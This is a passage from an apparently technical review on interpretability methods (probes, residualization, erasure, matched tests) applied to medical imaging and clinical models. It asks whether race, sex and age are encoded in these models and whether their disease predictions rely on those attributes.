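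Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is uninformative if any kind of map is allowed, because under their assumptions some map makes any network match any algorithm that solves the same task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for each possible output, every layer has an activation that produces it. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the inputs from their activations, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and select an activation that produces that output, so the map itself does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

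Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used language models whose task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm determines the order of the names and then picks one. With nonlinear maps, swaps produced the algorithm's answer 100% of the time in models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

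This problem is the causal counterpart of a probe that learns the task by itself, and similar precautions expose it, such as testing an untrained network or using new test material. When the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training, the nonlinear maps no longer worked well.

The proof no longer applies if the map is restricted to linear functions, but this restriction assumes that the network encodes the property linearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend the restriction when there is reason to believe that assumption. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how complex a map can be before its success stops being evidence about the network.

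## Patient characteristics decoded from clinical models

Networks trained to predict self-reported race from chest X-rays reach AUROCs of about 0.98, which shows that the images contain a great deal of information about race. Linear probes have also predicted race from the activations of networks trained only to detect disease, with AUROCs between about 0.64 and 0.86. Some of the information is therefore linearly decodable from a disease model, but that doesn't mean the model's predictions depend on it.

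### Networks trained to predict race

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard image networks to predict whether a patient was Black, White or Asian. Their article is the journal version of the preprint by Banerjee and colleagues. These networks are not probes, because the researchers trained the whole network to predict race. Most of the data came from three collections of chest X-rays, with about 680,000 images of 209,000 patients in total: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta.

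They tested each network on new patients from the same collection and, where they could, on patients from other collections. For images other than chest X-rays, the networks only had to distinguish Black patients from White ones:

| Images | AUROC, same collection | AUROC, other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Neck X-rays | 0.91 | not tested |
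| Hand X-rays | 0.87 | not tested |
| Mammograms | 0.81 | not tested |

The scores for chest X-rays fell only a little at other hospitals, so the networks cannot have relied mainly on practices specific to one hospital.

Gichoya and colleagues then tested simpler explanations, such as the possibility that the networks were only measuring differences in body size between racial groups. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of just 0.55. Disease labels alone reached at most 0.61, as did breast density combined with age. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body size reached 0.65. The image networks also did nearly as well as before among patients with similar body-mass index (0.92 to 0.99) and among patients whose X-rays showed no disease (0.91 to 0.95).

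These tests make it unlikely that any of the recorded factors explains the result. They are weaker evidence against body shape in general, because body-mass index combines only height and weight, while an X-ray shows much more of how a body is built. A network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached an AUROC of only 0.75, which fits less well with the other results. Disease may contribute more than the labels suggest, or the balanced training set may have been too small.

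The signal came from more than one part of the image. Banerjee and colleagues divided X-rays into nine squares and trained networks to distinguish White patients from all others. With any one square blacked out, the AUROC was still 0.90 or 0.91. With only one square visible, it was 0.87 or 0.88 for squares in the top row and between 0.60 and 0.75 for those in the bottom row. When they clipped the brightest pixels to hide differences in bone density, the AUROC for Black patients was still about 0.95. Networks also did well on images filtered so heavily that the team's radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

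### How the X-ray was taken

A signal spread over the whole image could come from the way the hospital took the picture as well as from the patient's body. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested how well race can be predicted from the shades of grey in an X-ray, without their locations. For each of 298,827 X-rays, they calculated the percentage of pixels with each shade. Decision trees fitted to these percentages predicted race with an AUROC of 0.77.

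Gichoya and colleagues found that average pixel values predicted race no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). The useful information must therefore lie in how the shades are distributed around the average. Both the body and the equipment affect that distribution, so we cannot tell from this result which is responsible.

The evidence is better for one technical factor, the direction of the X-ray beam. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite a 2024 study by Lotter that found view position and other recording settings to be major contributors to race detection. The beam can pass through the chest from back to front, usually with the patient standing, or from front to back, as is common with portable machines brought to the bed. In Kim and colleagues' MIMIC-CXR sample, 60.5% of the images were taken front to back with a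 portable machine. If one racial group has more such images than another, the view gives a clue to race.

Gichoya and colleagues had argued against this kind of explanation, because patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert went through the same locations and processes regardless of race. They also found that networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment still predicted race well. This makes differences between machines a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out differences in view, because a hospital can use the same equipment differently depending on how ill the patient is.

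The signal may also be partly specific to the United States. According to the conference abstract *Lost in Translation* (2026), classifiers for sex and age trained on US chest X-rays worked well on X-rays from other countries, but the race classifiers did not. The racial proportions they predicted differed substantially from what national census data imply. The comparison is rough, since hospital patients are not a random sample of the population, but it gives some reason to doubt that the networks detect a physical marker of race that is the same everywhere.

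### Reading race from a disease model

Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether a network trained for another task picks up race. They trained a DenseNet-121 to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR, removed its prediction layer and froze the rest. They then trained a new softmax layer, a linear probe in Alain and Bengio's sense, to predict race from the last hidden activation. Its AUROC was 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.86 for Black patients and 0.84 for White patients. On a network trained to recognize individual patients, the figures were 0.90, 0.83 and 0.87.

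Banerjee and colleagues called this "highly concerning" and concluded that networks are likely to learn unintended cues related to race and use them in their decisions. But the probe's scores alone don't support either part of that conclusion. Showing that the disease model had learned the cues would require comparing it with a network that could not have learned them.

Glocker and colleagues made that comparison with the same patients and the same division into training and test sets. Besides a disease model trained on all patients in the CheXpert sample of 127,118 scans, they probed three other networks. One had learned to detect disease from X-rays of White patients only. Another had learned to classify everyday photographs from ImageNet, and the last had random weights. The table shows the AUROC for each racial group:

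| Network under the probe | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease model, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease model, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Photograph classifier | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The model trained only on White patients could not have learned an association between race and disease, because race did not vary in its training data. The photograph classifier was not trained on X-rays. Yet probes predicted race from both networks about as well as from the full disease model. Results for sex were similar, with AUROCs above 0.90 for all three trained networks.

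The disease model encodes race in the sense that a linear probe can recover it. But the baselines undermine the claim that the model learned this from training on a racially mixed group of patients. General visual features seem to be enough for an AUROC of about 0.78. This is more plausible given that Burns and colleagues reached 0.77 using only shades of grey, though with different patients and a nonlinear classifier.

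### Three ways two tasks can relate

Glocker and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain why a probe cannot show whether a model uses the information it encodes. In their example, a network classifies objects by colour, and we want to know whether it relies on their shape. They describe three scenarios, which apply equally to disease and race.

In scenario A, colour depends on one feature and shape on another. A network trained to predict colour needs only the colour feature, and a probe for shape fails if it receives only that feature.

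In scenario B, both tasks need the same features but combine them differently. Suppose that a layer produces two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The patient has the disease if x₁ + x₂ is positive, and belongs to group 1 if x₁ − x₂ is positive:

| Activation | Disease score, x₁ + x₂ | Group score, x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | −2 |
| (0, −2) | −2 | 2 |
| (−2, 0) | −2 | −2 |

The network needs both numbers to detect the disease, and a probe can combine the same two numbers to identify the group perfectly. But the disease score is 2 for every sick patient and −2 for every healthy one, regardless of group.

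In scenario C, the disease and group labels are correlated, so solving one task largely solves the other. If every sick patient belonged to group 1 and every healthy patient to the other group, the same weights would work for both tasks. A disease model might then be relying on signs of group membership.

A probe succeeds in both B and C and can score perfectly in either, so its score does not help to tell them apart. Glocker and colleagues therefore call a positive result a necessary but not sufficient condition for saying that a model uses the information. They compare the probe to a diagnostic test with 100% sensitivity but unknown specificity.

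The claim of 100% sensitivity is reasonable for the probed layer, because the model's output is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, but it assumes a well-fitted probe and enough data. The claim would be too strong for an earlier layer, because there are nonlinear steps between that layer and the output.

### Resampled test sets and the multitask model

Since the probe could not separate scenarios B and C, Glocker and colleagues looked at the model's predictions. They chose one threshold for all patients, so that 20% of those with an abnormality would be wrongly labelled "no finding". Among Black patients with an abnormality, the share was 23% in CheXpert and 25% in MIMIC-CXR.

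The racial groups in the test sets also differed in ways that could cause such a gap. Black patients in CheXpert were on average five to eight years younger than the others, and 33% of their scans showed pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), compared with 41% of White patients' scans. Glocker and colleagues therefore resampled the test sets, using some scans more than once, so that the groups matched in size, age and frequency of disease. The rate of wrong "no finding" labels for Black patients then fell to 20% in CheXpert and 21% in MIMIC-CXR.

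Resampling did not remove the gap for pleural effusion. The model detected 71% of cases in Black patients and 77% in White patients on the original CheXpert test set, and 72% and 78% on the resampled one. The make-up of the test set therefore explained most of one gap but not the other, although the model and its encoding of race were the same.

Next, they trained a multitask model, in which one shared network feeds three prediction layers, for disease, sex and race. Training with the sex and race labels did not improve disease detection, as it might have if sex or race were informative about disease. On CheXpert, the AUROC was 0.86 for both "no finding" and pleural effusion, compared with 0.87 for the ordinary disease model.

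The extra labels for race and sex were not redundant. A probe on the ordinary model predicted both less well than the multitask model did, with an average AUROC about 0.17 lower for race and 0.07 lower for sex. Race is therefore much harder to read from the ordinary model's last hidden layer than it could be from a layer of the same size.

Glocker and colleagues also examined the principal components of the activations. In the multitask model, sex dominated the first component, disease the second, and race the third and fourth. The racial groups had similar distributions along the disease component, which resembles scenario B. This is better evidence that disease and race are separate than their dominating different components, because principal components are always perpendicular.

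In the ordinary model, plots showed no clear pattern for race or sex, though younger patients clustered with "no finding". Statistical tests were more sensitive than the plots, and even on the resampled test set, the model's scores for pleural effusion were distributed differently for Black patients than for White or Asian patients. Glocker and colleagues concluded that they had no strong evidence that the model used race, but that they could have missed weak associations. Determining whether the model uses race requires tests that examine or change how the output depends on the encoded attribute.

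### Lower and higher scores in later chest X-ray models

Probes can find very different amounts of race information in models of the same design. Sutariya and Petersen trained a DenseNet-121 to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR, as Banerjee and colleagues had done, but a race classifier on the frozen model reached an average AUROC of only 0.639, and 0.623 on CheXpert.

Several choices could explain the lower score. Sutariya and Petersen used only frontal views and one image per patient, and they rotated and flipped images during training. Their test set of 1,430 images balanced 11 disease labels across the racial groups and included Hispanic patients as a fourth group. They did not vary these choices one at a time, so we can't tell which mattered. They started from a network trained on ImageNet, which Glocker and colleagues had shown can provide race information by itself.

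Sutariya and Petersen tested two ways of removing the area around the lungs from the images. Cropping each image to a box around the lungs lowered the race AUROC on CheXpert from 0.623 to 0.593 and hardly affected disease detection. Blacking out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them lowered the race AUROC to 0.566, but disease detection also fell, from 0.742 to 0.696. They interpret the lower race AUROC as a sign that the layer encoded less about race. But on MIMIC-CXR, where they had trained the race classifier, neither method made much difference. Cropping may therefore have affected how well the classifier transferred to another hospital more than how much the layer encoded.

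Foundation models, which are trained on large datasets and then adapted for many tasks, may encode patient characteristics more strongly than disease models do. A follow-up study compared a foundation model with a disease model on the same 127,118 X-rays. RSNA's *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023) reports that the features related to disease detection differed significantly between male and female patients and between Asian and Black patients. Sutariya and Petersen add that the differences between racial groups were larger in the foundation model.

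### A probe and three radiologists

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared radiologists with a linear probe on CheXzero, one of the models that Sourget and colleagues tested. They selected 480 images from MIMIC-CXR, balanced by sex, age group and race, and fitted a logistic regression to the frozen model's second-to-last layer. Three radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience in chest imaging, judged the same attributes from the images alone.

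The probe had an AUROC of 0.92 for female patients, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40, and 0.78 for Black patients. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and only slightly better than guessing on race.

The comparison favours the probe, which learned from labelled examples, whereas the radiologists had no training for the task and did not know how common each group was. It shows that radiologists do not already read these attributes from an X-ray, but not whether people could learn to see them. The result also does not show that CheXzero learned about race from its training, since Glocker and colleagues obtained the same AUROC for Black patients from a model trained to classify photographs, though on CheXpert images.

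The scores are also less precise than they appear. Yang and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.78 for Black patients, but with 480 images, a quarter of them from Black patients, the margin should be about 0.05 in each direction.

Sourget and colleagues got an average AUROC of only 0.75 for sex from CheXzero with a linear probe, but 0.93 with a small neural network. Yang and colleagues reached 0.92 with a linear probe on the same model. The two studies used different data, but Yang and colleagues' result suggests that the linear probe in the other study was poorly fitted and that CheXzero does not encode sex mainly in a nonlinear form.

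### Mammograms

Khara, Trivedi and colleagues (2024), in *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, applied the approach of Glocker and colleagues to breast density, a risk factor for cancer. They used 69,697 mammography examinations of 23,057 women at Emory and trained networks to sort them into four density categories. One network learned from Black participants only, one from White participants only, and one from both. The researchers then froze each network and trained a new last layer to distinguish Black from White participants:

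| Network | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Trained to predict race | 0.95 |
| Density model, Black participants only | 0.81 |
| Density model, White participants only | 0.83 |
| Density model, both groups | 0.79 |

The density model trained on both groups scored slightly lower than the single-group models, whereas it should have scored higher if training on both groups had taught it to distinguish them. As with chest X-rays, race could be decoded from features learned from patients of a single race.

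Breast density itself cannot account for much of the signal, because Gichoya and colleagues could predict race from it with an AUROC of only 0.54. The density models must therefore have retained other features of the mammogram that differ between racial groups.

All three density models were about equally accurate for Black, White and Asian women, placing 80% to 83% of examinations in the right category, even though the training data included no Asian women. Khara and colleagues see this and the probe results as reason to be confident that the models do not use race to predict density. The similar accuracy is reassuring for patients, but it is indirect evidence of how the models work, because a model could use race and still make errors at the same rate in each group.

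The study also shows why a probe and a dedicated network should be compared on the same data. Gichoya and colleagues' dedicated network for mammograms, also trained at Emory, had an AUROC of 0.81, no better than Khara and colleagues' probes. A dedicated network's performance indicates only the minimum amount of information about race in the images, since a better-trained network may find more.

### Tissue slides

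In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) extended the search to microscope slides of stained tissue. They collected 1.3 million slides covering 25 organs from 257,322 patients of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. A frozen foundation model turned each small tile of a slide into 384 numbers. The classifiers that took these numbers as input used attention pooling across the tiles, which makes them more flexible than linear probes.

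Averaged over organs, the AUROC was 0.828 for sex, 0.733 for age group and 0.662 for race. For sex, the researchers left out organs such as the prostate and the ovaries, where the answer would be obvious. The AUROC for race ranged from 0.526 in the pancreas to 0.793 in the skin, where pigment is one plausible explanation. The AUROC for sex was highest in stomach tissue, at 0.970, which has no such obvious explanation.

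Differences in disease may explain part of this signal, but not all of it. When Chen and colleagues trained the classifiers on groups of cases with similar diagnoses, the AUROC for race in skin fell to 0.728. The figures for age should be read with more caution than those for sex and race, because the researchers split the data by case for age and by patient for the other two. Tissue from one person could therefore appear in both the training and the validation data for age.

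### Clinical notes and health records

Text about patients often states their characteristics outright. A note that begins with "a 60-year-old woman" states age and sex, so a probe only has to detect those words. That is why Hai and Li's linear probes did so well on sentences with explicit markers. Glocker and colleagues point out that tables of patient data can also list these characteristics explicitly. If a health-record model receives sex as an input, a successful probe for sex shows only that the layer has retained it.

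Research on clinical text has therefore focused on where a model stores these characteristics and how they affect its output. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) examined the language model OLMo-7B-Instruct and found that information about a patient's gender was concentrated in a small part of the model's activations, while information about race was more spread out. The researchers could also control the encoded characteristics to study their effect on clinical tasks. They tested only one model and barely varied the prompts.

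*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examines a version of BERT trained further on hospital notes from MIMIC-III, a database of more than 40,000 patients. The audit inserts descriptions of patients into sentence templates and compares the probabilities the model gives to particular words across four racial groups and two gender categories. This method is sometimes called probing too, but it measures associations in the model's output and uses no classifier on the activations, so its results cannot be compared with the AUROCs from medical images.

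### What recorded race can mean

The imaging studies show that linear probes can often decode self-reported race from clinical models trained for other tasks, but they don't establish what the probes detect. Neither a probe's success nor the AUROC of 0.98 achieved by a network trained to predict race is evidence that race is a biological category.

Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social construct and note that genetic variation is greater within racial groups than between them. Chen and colleagues describe self-reported race as an imperfect proxy for genetic ancestry that also captures social, environmental and healthcare-related factors. People who share a racial label in one country may still differ on average from others in ancestry, living conditions, illnesses and medical care, and any of these could leave traces in an image. A classifier can combine these traces even if no single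 trace appears in the images of everyone in the group.

Racial categories also vary between studies. Gichoya and colleagues excluded Hispanic patients because hospitals recorded this category inconsistently. Sutariya and Petersen treated them as one of four groups, and Chen and colleagues as one of five, with each patient in only one. In Gichoya and colleagues' data, race was unknown for 28% of patients in CheXpert and 15% in MIMIC-CXR. An AUROC for "race" therefore measures how well a classifier reproduces one set of labels among the patients who have them.

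A social category such as race may still be the right one for studying discrimination. Gichoya and colleagues argue that biased medical decisions follow from racial identity and not from genetic ancestry, which clinicians almost never know. They recommend that imaging datasets include self-reported race where possible, because without it nobody can check whether a model makes more errors for one group than for another.

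## Whether disease predictions depend on the encoded attribute

Researchers who decode race or sex from a disease model often suggest that its diagnoses rely on that information. According to *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (2023), chest X-ray classifiers encode age, sex and race, which "thus can have a strong influence" on later predictions. Sutariya and Petersen write more cautiously that success at predicting race suggests models "may be relying on" demographic signals instead of medical ones. To explain why CheXzero performed unequally across groups, Yang and colleagues measured what it encodes.

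The two most direct tests of whether disease classifiers rely on encoded attributes, both from 2026, remove attributes from frozen embeddings and measure how much worse a classifier becomes. Kim and colleagues found that removing sex or race made almost no difference. Sharma found that removing sex and age together made the classifier worse, and tried to establish why.

### Residualization

Kim and colleagues used 230,697 frontal chest X-rays of 60,518 patients from MIMIC-CXR. Hospital records supplied 24 attributes for each patient: age, sex, race, body-mass index and 20 conditions, such as heart failure. Radiology reports supplied labels for ten findings, such as pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. The main analysis covers six image models, none of them trained on these X-rays.

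For every combination of attribute, finding and model, 1,440 in all, Kim and colleagues carried out a procedure called residualization:

1. Fit a linear regression that predicts each number in the embedding from the attribute.
2. Subtract the predicted values. The remainders are the residuals.
3. Train one logistic regression to detect the finding from the original embeddings, and another to detect it from the residuals.
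4. Subtract the second classifier's AUROC from the first's. The difference is the "dependence" on the attribute.

Suppose one number in the embedding is 3 and 5 for two men, and 1 and 3 for two women. The regression predicts the group averages, 4 and 2, so the residuals are −1 and 1 in both groups. For a binary attribute, residualization therefore gives both groups the same average embedding. Belrose and colleagues proved that when these averages are equal, no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than a constant guess.

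### Odds ratios

Kim and colleagues also measured how strongly each attribute goes together with each finding, using odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Suppose a hospital has X-rays of 100 patients with heart failure and 100 without:

| | Fluid in the lungs | No fluid in the lungs |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | a = 60 | b = 40 |
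| No heart failure | c = 30 | d = 70 |

The odds of fluid are 60/40 = 1.5 with heart failure and 30/70 = 0.43 without it. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second:

OR = (a/b) / (c/d) = ad / bc = 3.5

An odds ratio of 1 means no association. Ratios of 3.5 and 1/3.5 describe equally strong associations in opposite directions, and their logarithms differ only in sign, so Kim and colleagues take the absolute value of the logarithm. The formula is undefined if b or c is zero. The usual remedy, according to *Bias of Odds Ratio Estimate in Fisher's Exact Test* (Liu, 2026), is to add 0.5 to every cell, which Kim and colleagues did for all their tables. Here it would change the ratio only from 3.5 to 3.45.

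### Strongly encoded, weakly needed

The table shows some of the 24 attributes, with averages over the six models and ten findings. The third column is the average absolute logarithm of the odds ratio:

| Attribute | AUROC of a linear probe | Association with findings | Loss of AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.383 | 0.018 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.347 | 0.015 |
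| Age | (R² = 0.555) | 0.226 | 0.012 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.708 | 0.354 | 0.011 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.830 | 0.237 | 0.0015 |
| Sex | 0.942 | 0.091 | under 0.001 |
| Smoking history | 0.649 | 0.109 | under 0.001 |

Linear probes decoded sex better than any other attribute, but removing it barely worsened the disease predictions. Removing heart failure worsened them the most, although the probes decoded it much less well. If predictions relied more on attributes that are easier to decode, the order of these effects should have been roughly the reverse.

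Odds ratios predicted the losses much better, explaining 50.6% of the variation across the 1,440 combinations. Adding the strength of encoding explained only another 0.6 percentage points. All six models ranked the attributes in nearly the same order (rank correlations of 0.969 or more), so the choice of model hardly mattered.

Race and age have about the same average association with the findings, but removing age caused a loss eight times as large, so the averages don't fully explain the losses. Kim and colleagues suggest that the association for race is concentrated in a few findings and arises largely through other conditions, such as heart disease. They also left out each finding in turn and predicted its losses with a regression fitted to the other nine. For four of the ten findings, the regression predicted the losses less accurately than a constant did.

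### What a loss of AUROC can show

Part of the link between odds ratios and losses comes from residualization itself. In the earlier example, the embedding has one number for disease and one for the group, and 87.5% of group 1 and 12.5% of group −1 are sick. If the disease number also varied randomly between patients, with a standard deviation of 1, the best linear classifier would use both numbers and have an AUROC of 0.97. A classifier using only the disease number would have an AUROC of 0.92. Residualization would lower the AUROC to 0.71, because the groups also differ in their average disease number, and subtracting those averages removes much of the disease signal.

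Only 0.05 of the loss in this example comes from losing the group number. The rest comes from damage to the disease signal, and that damage grows with the association between group and disease. The large losses for heart failure could therefore come from either source. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not show a causal effect, and describe odds ratios and dependence as two correlated measurements.

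The small losses for sex and race show that a linear classifier fitted to these embeddings can detect the findings about equally well without any linear information about either attribute. This does not prove that the original classifier ignored them, because Kim and colleagues trained a new classifier after each removal, which could make up for the missing information with other features. AUROC can also stay the same when individual scores change. In the earlier example with the output weights (2, 0.5), changing a patient's group moved the score by 1, but every sick patient still scored above every healthy one.

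Removing these attributes also had little effect on predictive performance in other datasets. On CheXpert, Askari and Golnari used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together, which lowered the AUROC for disease by about 0.02 with one model and 0.01 with another. Kim and colleagues found about the same drop for age alone. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* describes a similar experiment on pathology reports. Removing the features that cancer-site prediction shared with race prediction changed a combined accuracy score by at most 1.1 percentage points for White, Black and Asian patients.

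The models' predictions depended little on race, but their performance still differed between racial groups. Kim and colleagues compared the AUROC for White, Black, Asian and other patients, and the difference between the best and worst group averaged 0.069 over nine models. In the six main models, residualizing race changed the gap only from 0.071 to 0.070, while removing race together with heart failure and atrial fibrillation widened it to 0.079. Some of this gap is probably chance, because some of the groups were small and the difference between the best and worst of four groups is never negative.

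### Shortcut or shared biology

Sharma (2026) points out in *Shortcut or Overlap?* that when erasing an attribute lowers accuracy, there are at least two possible explanations. Glaucoma, an eye disease, is more common in older people, and both glaucoma and ageing change the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. A model might use age as a shortcut, giving a high glaucoma score to any retina that looks old. Or the signs of glaucoma might partly resemble those of ageing, which Sharma calls an "overlap", so that erasing age also erases signs of the disease.

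Sharma regards the shortcut as a fairness problem, because the model would flag healthy older patients. Other researchers see a possible benefit in learning from age. *ECG trained artificial intelligence for the detection of patients* compares two models that detect poor blood supply to the heart, one trained on patients matched by age and sex and one on unmatched patients. The models performed about equally well overall, but the researchers suggest that the unmatched one may suit clinical practice better because it also learned how risk changes with age. However, a model can be useful overall and still raise more false alarms among older people.

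The two explanations imply different results in a group of patients where age and sex are unrelated to the disease. If the model uses age and sex as a shortcut, erasing them should not worsen its disease predictions in this group, because the shortcut would no longer help. Erasing them should still worsen the predictions if the features that encode age and sex are also part of how the disease looks.

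### The matched test

Sharma creates such a group by pairing each sick patient with someone without the disease who is of the same sex and at most two years older or younger. Age and sex are still encoded in the matched images, but they no longer help predict the label. *SHORTKIT-ML* likewise reports that demographic information remains detectable among chest X-ray patients with the same diagnosis.

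The test then has these steps:

1. Train a logistic regression to detect the disease in the matched patients.
2. Compute the difference-of-means directions for sex and for being 60 or older, and project both out of the embeddings.
3. Retrain the classifier and measure the loss of AUROC.
4. Reassign the patients' ages and sexes at random, compute two new directions from them, and measure the loss from erasing those instead.
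5. Subtract the average loss over 20 such reassignments from the real loss. The result is the excess loss.

The shuffled control serves the same purpose as the random directions in amnesic probing. For an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), erasing sex and age from an early layer of one model lowered performance by 0.023 among patients matched by age, while erasing the shuffled directions lowered it by 0.024. The first drop is therefore not evidence of an overlap between the disease prediction and these attributes.

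Training on the matched patients matters too. *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening* describes a study that matched patients only for testing and reused predictions from a classifier trained on everyone. The paper notes that such a classifier may still contain what it learned about demographics from the unmatched patients.

Sharma repeated the matching 20 times because a single set of pairs may be unrepresentative. The excess loss counts as an overlap only if it is large enough and appears in at least 18 of the 20 matchings.

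### Losses that vanish after matching

The images came from two collections of retinal photographs and one of chest X-rays. PAPILA covers 420 eyes of 210 people, and its healthy participants are younger than those with glaucoma. ODIR-5K covers 6,713 eyes, and age is only weakly associated with glaucoma in that dataset. The X-rays came from NIH ChestX-ray14, where Sharma compared patients who had cardiomegaly or pleural effusion with patients who had no finding. The sick patients were on average about five years older than those with no finding.

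Sharma tested three models in each setting. The table gives the range of losses, with negative values where the real erasure did less harm than the shuffled ones:

| Disease and data | Loss, all patients | Excess loss, matched by age | Excess loss, matched by age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | 0.032 to 0.090 | −0.017 to −0.003 | not tested |
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | 0.008 to 0.022 | −0.001 to 0.008 | within 0.001 of zero |
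| Cardiomegaly | 0.016 to 0.026 | 0.002 to 0.008 | within 0.001 of zero |
| Pleural effusion | 0.013 to 0.022 | within 0.001 of zero | within 0.001 of zero |

Erasure lowered AUROC in all 12 combinations of setting and model. Matching by age removed the loss on PAPILA and for pleural effusion. For cardiomegaly, a small loss remained in all three models after matching by age, but disappeared when Sharma also matched by sex. With matching by age alone, this remaining loss would have been mistaken for an effect of biology shared by ageing and the disease. Sharma concludes that every loss is best explained as a shortcut, through age alone in PAPILA and pleural effusion, and through age and sex in the other two settings.

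The results are good evidence that the losses depend on how age and sex relate to disease in the sample, but weaker evidence that the classifiers relied on age and sex to the same extent. In the example where residualization lowered the AUROC from 0.97 to 0.71, Sharma's projection would have the same effect. After matching, the groups would have the same average disease number, and erasing the group would cause no loss. The test would then attribute the whole original loss of 0.26 to a shortcut, although most of it came from accidental damage to the disease signal.

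The classifiers also appeared to follow age when scoring healthy eyes. On PAPILA, their scores for these eyes had a rank correlation with age of 0.26 to 0.30. An ophthalmologist examined 20 healthy eyes without knowing the patients' ages or scores. The ten eyes with the highest glaucoma scores came from people who were on average 15 years older than those with the ten lowest scores. She judged the optic cup, the hollow in the optic disc that glaucoma enlarges, to be similar in both groups. However, the high-scoring photographs were of poorer quality, which could also have affected the scores.

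### Checks with known answers

A test that misses real overlap would also find none, so Sharma checked the test by altering the data in ways that had a known correct answer.

Sharma strengthened the confounding by age in ODIR-5K by choosing younger controls for the glaucoma patients, which widened the average age gap from 5.3 to 9.3 years. With the retinal model RETFound, the loss on all patients rose from 0.030 to 0.058. The excess loss after matching hardly changed, from 0.006 to 0.005, as expected if matching removes confounding.

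To create an overlap between disease and age, Sharma shifted the embeddings of sick patients along the age direction, toward those of older patients. For cardiomegaly, a shift of half a standard deviation produced an excess loss of 0.024, far above any in the real X-ray data. The same shift in RETFound's glaucoma embeddings produced an excess loss of only 0.007, even though the loss on all patients was 0.125. The retrained classifier had apparently recovered much of the erased signal from correlated directions.

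When Sharma created labels that depended on age only as a shortcut, the test also wrongly detected an overlap in three of six attempts with one of the two models tested. The false excess losses reached about 0.005, so Sharma treats this as the test's resolution and does not interpret smaller values as overlap.

That resolution makes the conclusion firmer for X-rays than for retinal images. With RETFound, an artificial shift of a quarter of a standard deviation raised the loss on all patients from 0.022 to 0.081, but the excess loss was only 0.004. A real overlap of that size would have fallen below the threshold. Another problem is that PAPILA provided only 79 matched pairs. In a check on another layer of RETFound, the 95% interval for the change in AUROC was −0.019 to +0.057.

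### Why the results for sex differ

Kim and colleagues found almost no dependence on sex, whereas Sharma reports that all three chest X-ray models used sex as a shortcut for cardiomegaly. Their results differ less than these conclusions suggest. The loss Sharma measured for cardiomegaly was 0.016 to 0.026, but most of it disappeared when the patients were of similar age, and only 0.002 to 0.008 was attributed to sex.

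Averaging over findings could account for much of the remaining difference. Both studies tested the base version of DINOv2, a model trained on everyday photographs, and Sharma found an excess loss of 0.006 for it. If removing sex caused a loss of 0.006 for cardiomegaly and none for the other nine findings, the average in Kim and colleagues' table would be 0.0006.

The two studies also erased different attributes. Kim and colleagues removed only sex, so their classifier could still use all the information about age in the embedding. Sharma always removed sex and age together, and so could only infer the role of sex by comparing two kinds of matching.

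The choice of control patients probably matters as well. Kim and colleagues counted an X-ray as negative for a finding only if the report ruled that finding out, so their controls could have other diseases. Sharma's controls had no findings. Comparing sick patients with generally healthy ones can strengthen the association between demographics and the label, so that using demographics improves a classifier's predictions more. In Kim and colleagues' data, sex was only weakly associated with the findings on average.

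The difference in layer is a less likely explanation. Kim and colleagues used the last layer, while Sharma's main results come from a layer two-thirds of the way through each network. But when Sharma repeated the test at the last layer, erasing sex and age on all patients lowered performance on cardiomegaly by about as much as at the earlier layer (0.017 to 0.027).

The two studies agree that how strongly a model encodes an attribute does not show how much its disease predictions rely on it. On PAPILA, a linear probe explained 65% of the variance in age with RETFound and 34% with DINOv2, yet erasing age reduced performance more for DINOv2 (0.090 against 0.057). In both studies, reliance depended on how the attribute related to the disease in the data used to train the classifier. Neither retinal collection records ethnicity, and Sharma did not test race on the X-rays, so the evidence about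 race comes mainly from Kim and colleagues.

### What remains after linear removal

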